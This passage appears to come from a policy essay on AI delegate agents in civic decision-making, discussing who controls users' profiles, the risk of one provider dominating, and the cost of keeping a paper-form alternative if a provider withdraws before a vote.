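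A user who controlled her own agent would keep her profile on her own device or with a company she chose, as Hidalgo proposed for digital twins. No operator could then change every delegate at once or search all the profiles. But users would have to maintain the agents, and richer people could buy better ones. Most people might also accept whichever agent came with their phone. Few savers in Vanguard's pilot chose a voting policy, and if users of delegates behave the same way, one provider could end up serving 55 per cent of them without forcing anybody. Users need to be able to move their profile to another provider in a few minutes, and public bodies should not pick one provider as the default.

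A non-AI route, such as a paper form or a meeting, lets people refuse to use the AI system and still be heard. It works only if officials give its results the same weight as the system's and it doesn't take users much longer. Reading 5,000 paper forms at five minutes each would take about 417 hours of staff time, which a city could afford more easily than a village. Even a city couldn't handle a million forms if its AI provider withdrew a week before a vote. A rule that postpones the vote in that case would cost much less than keeping enough staff to read everyone's forms, and it would stop the provider from forcing a decision by threatening to leave.
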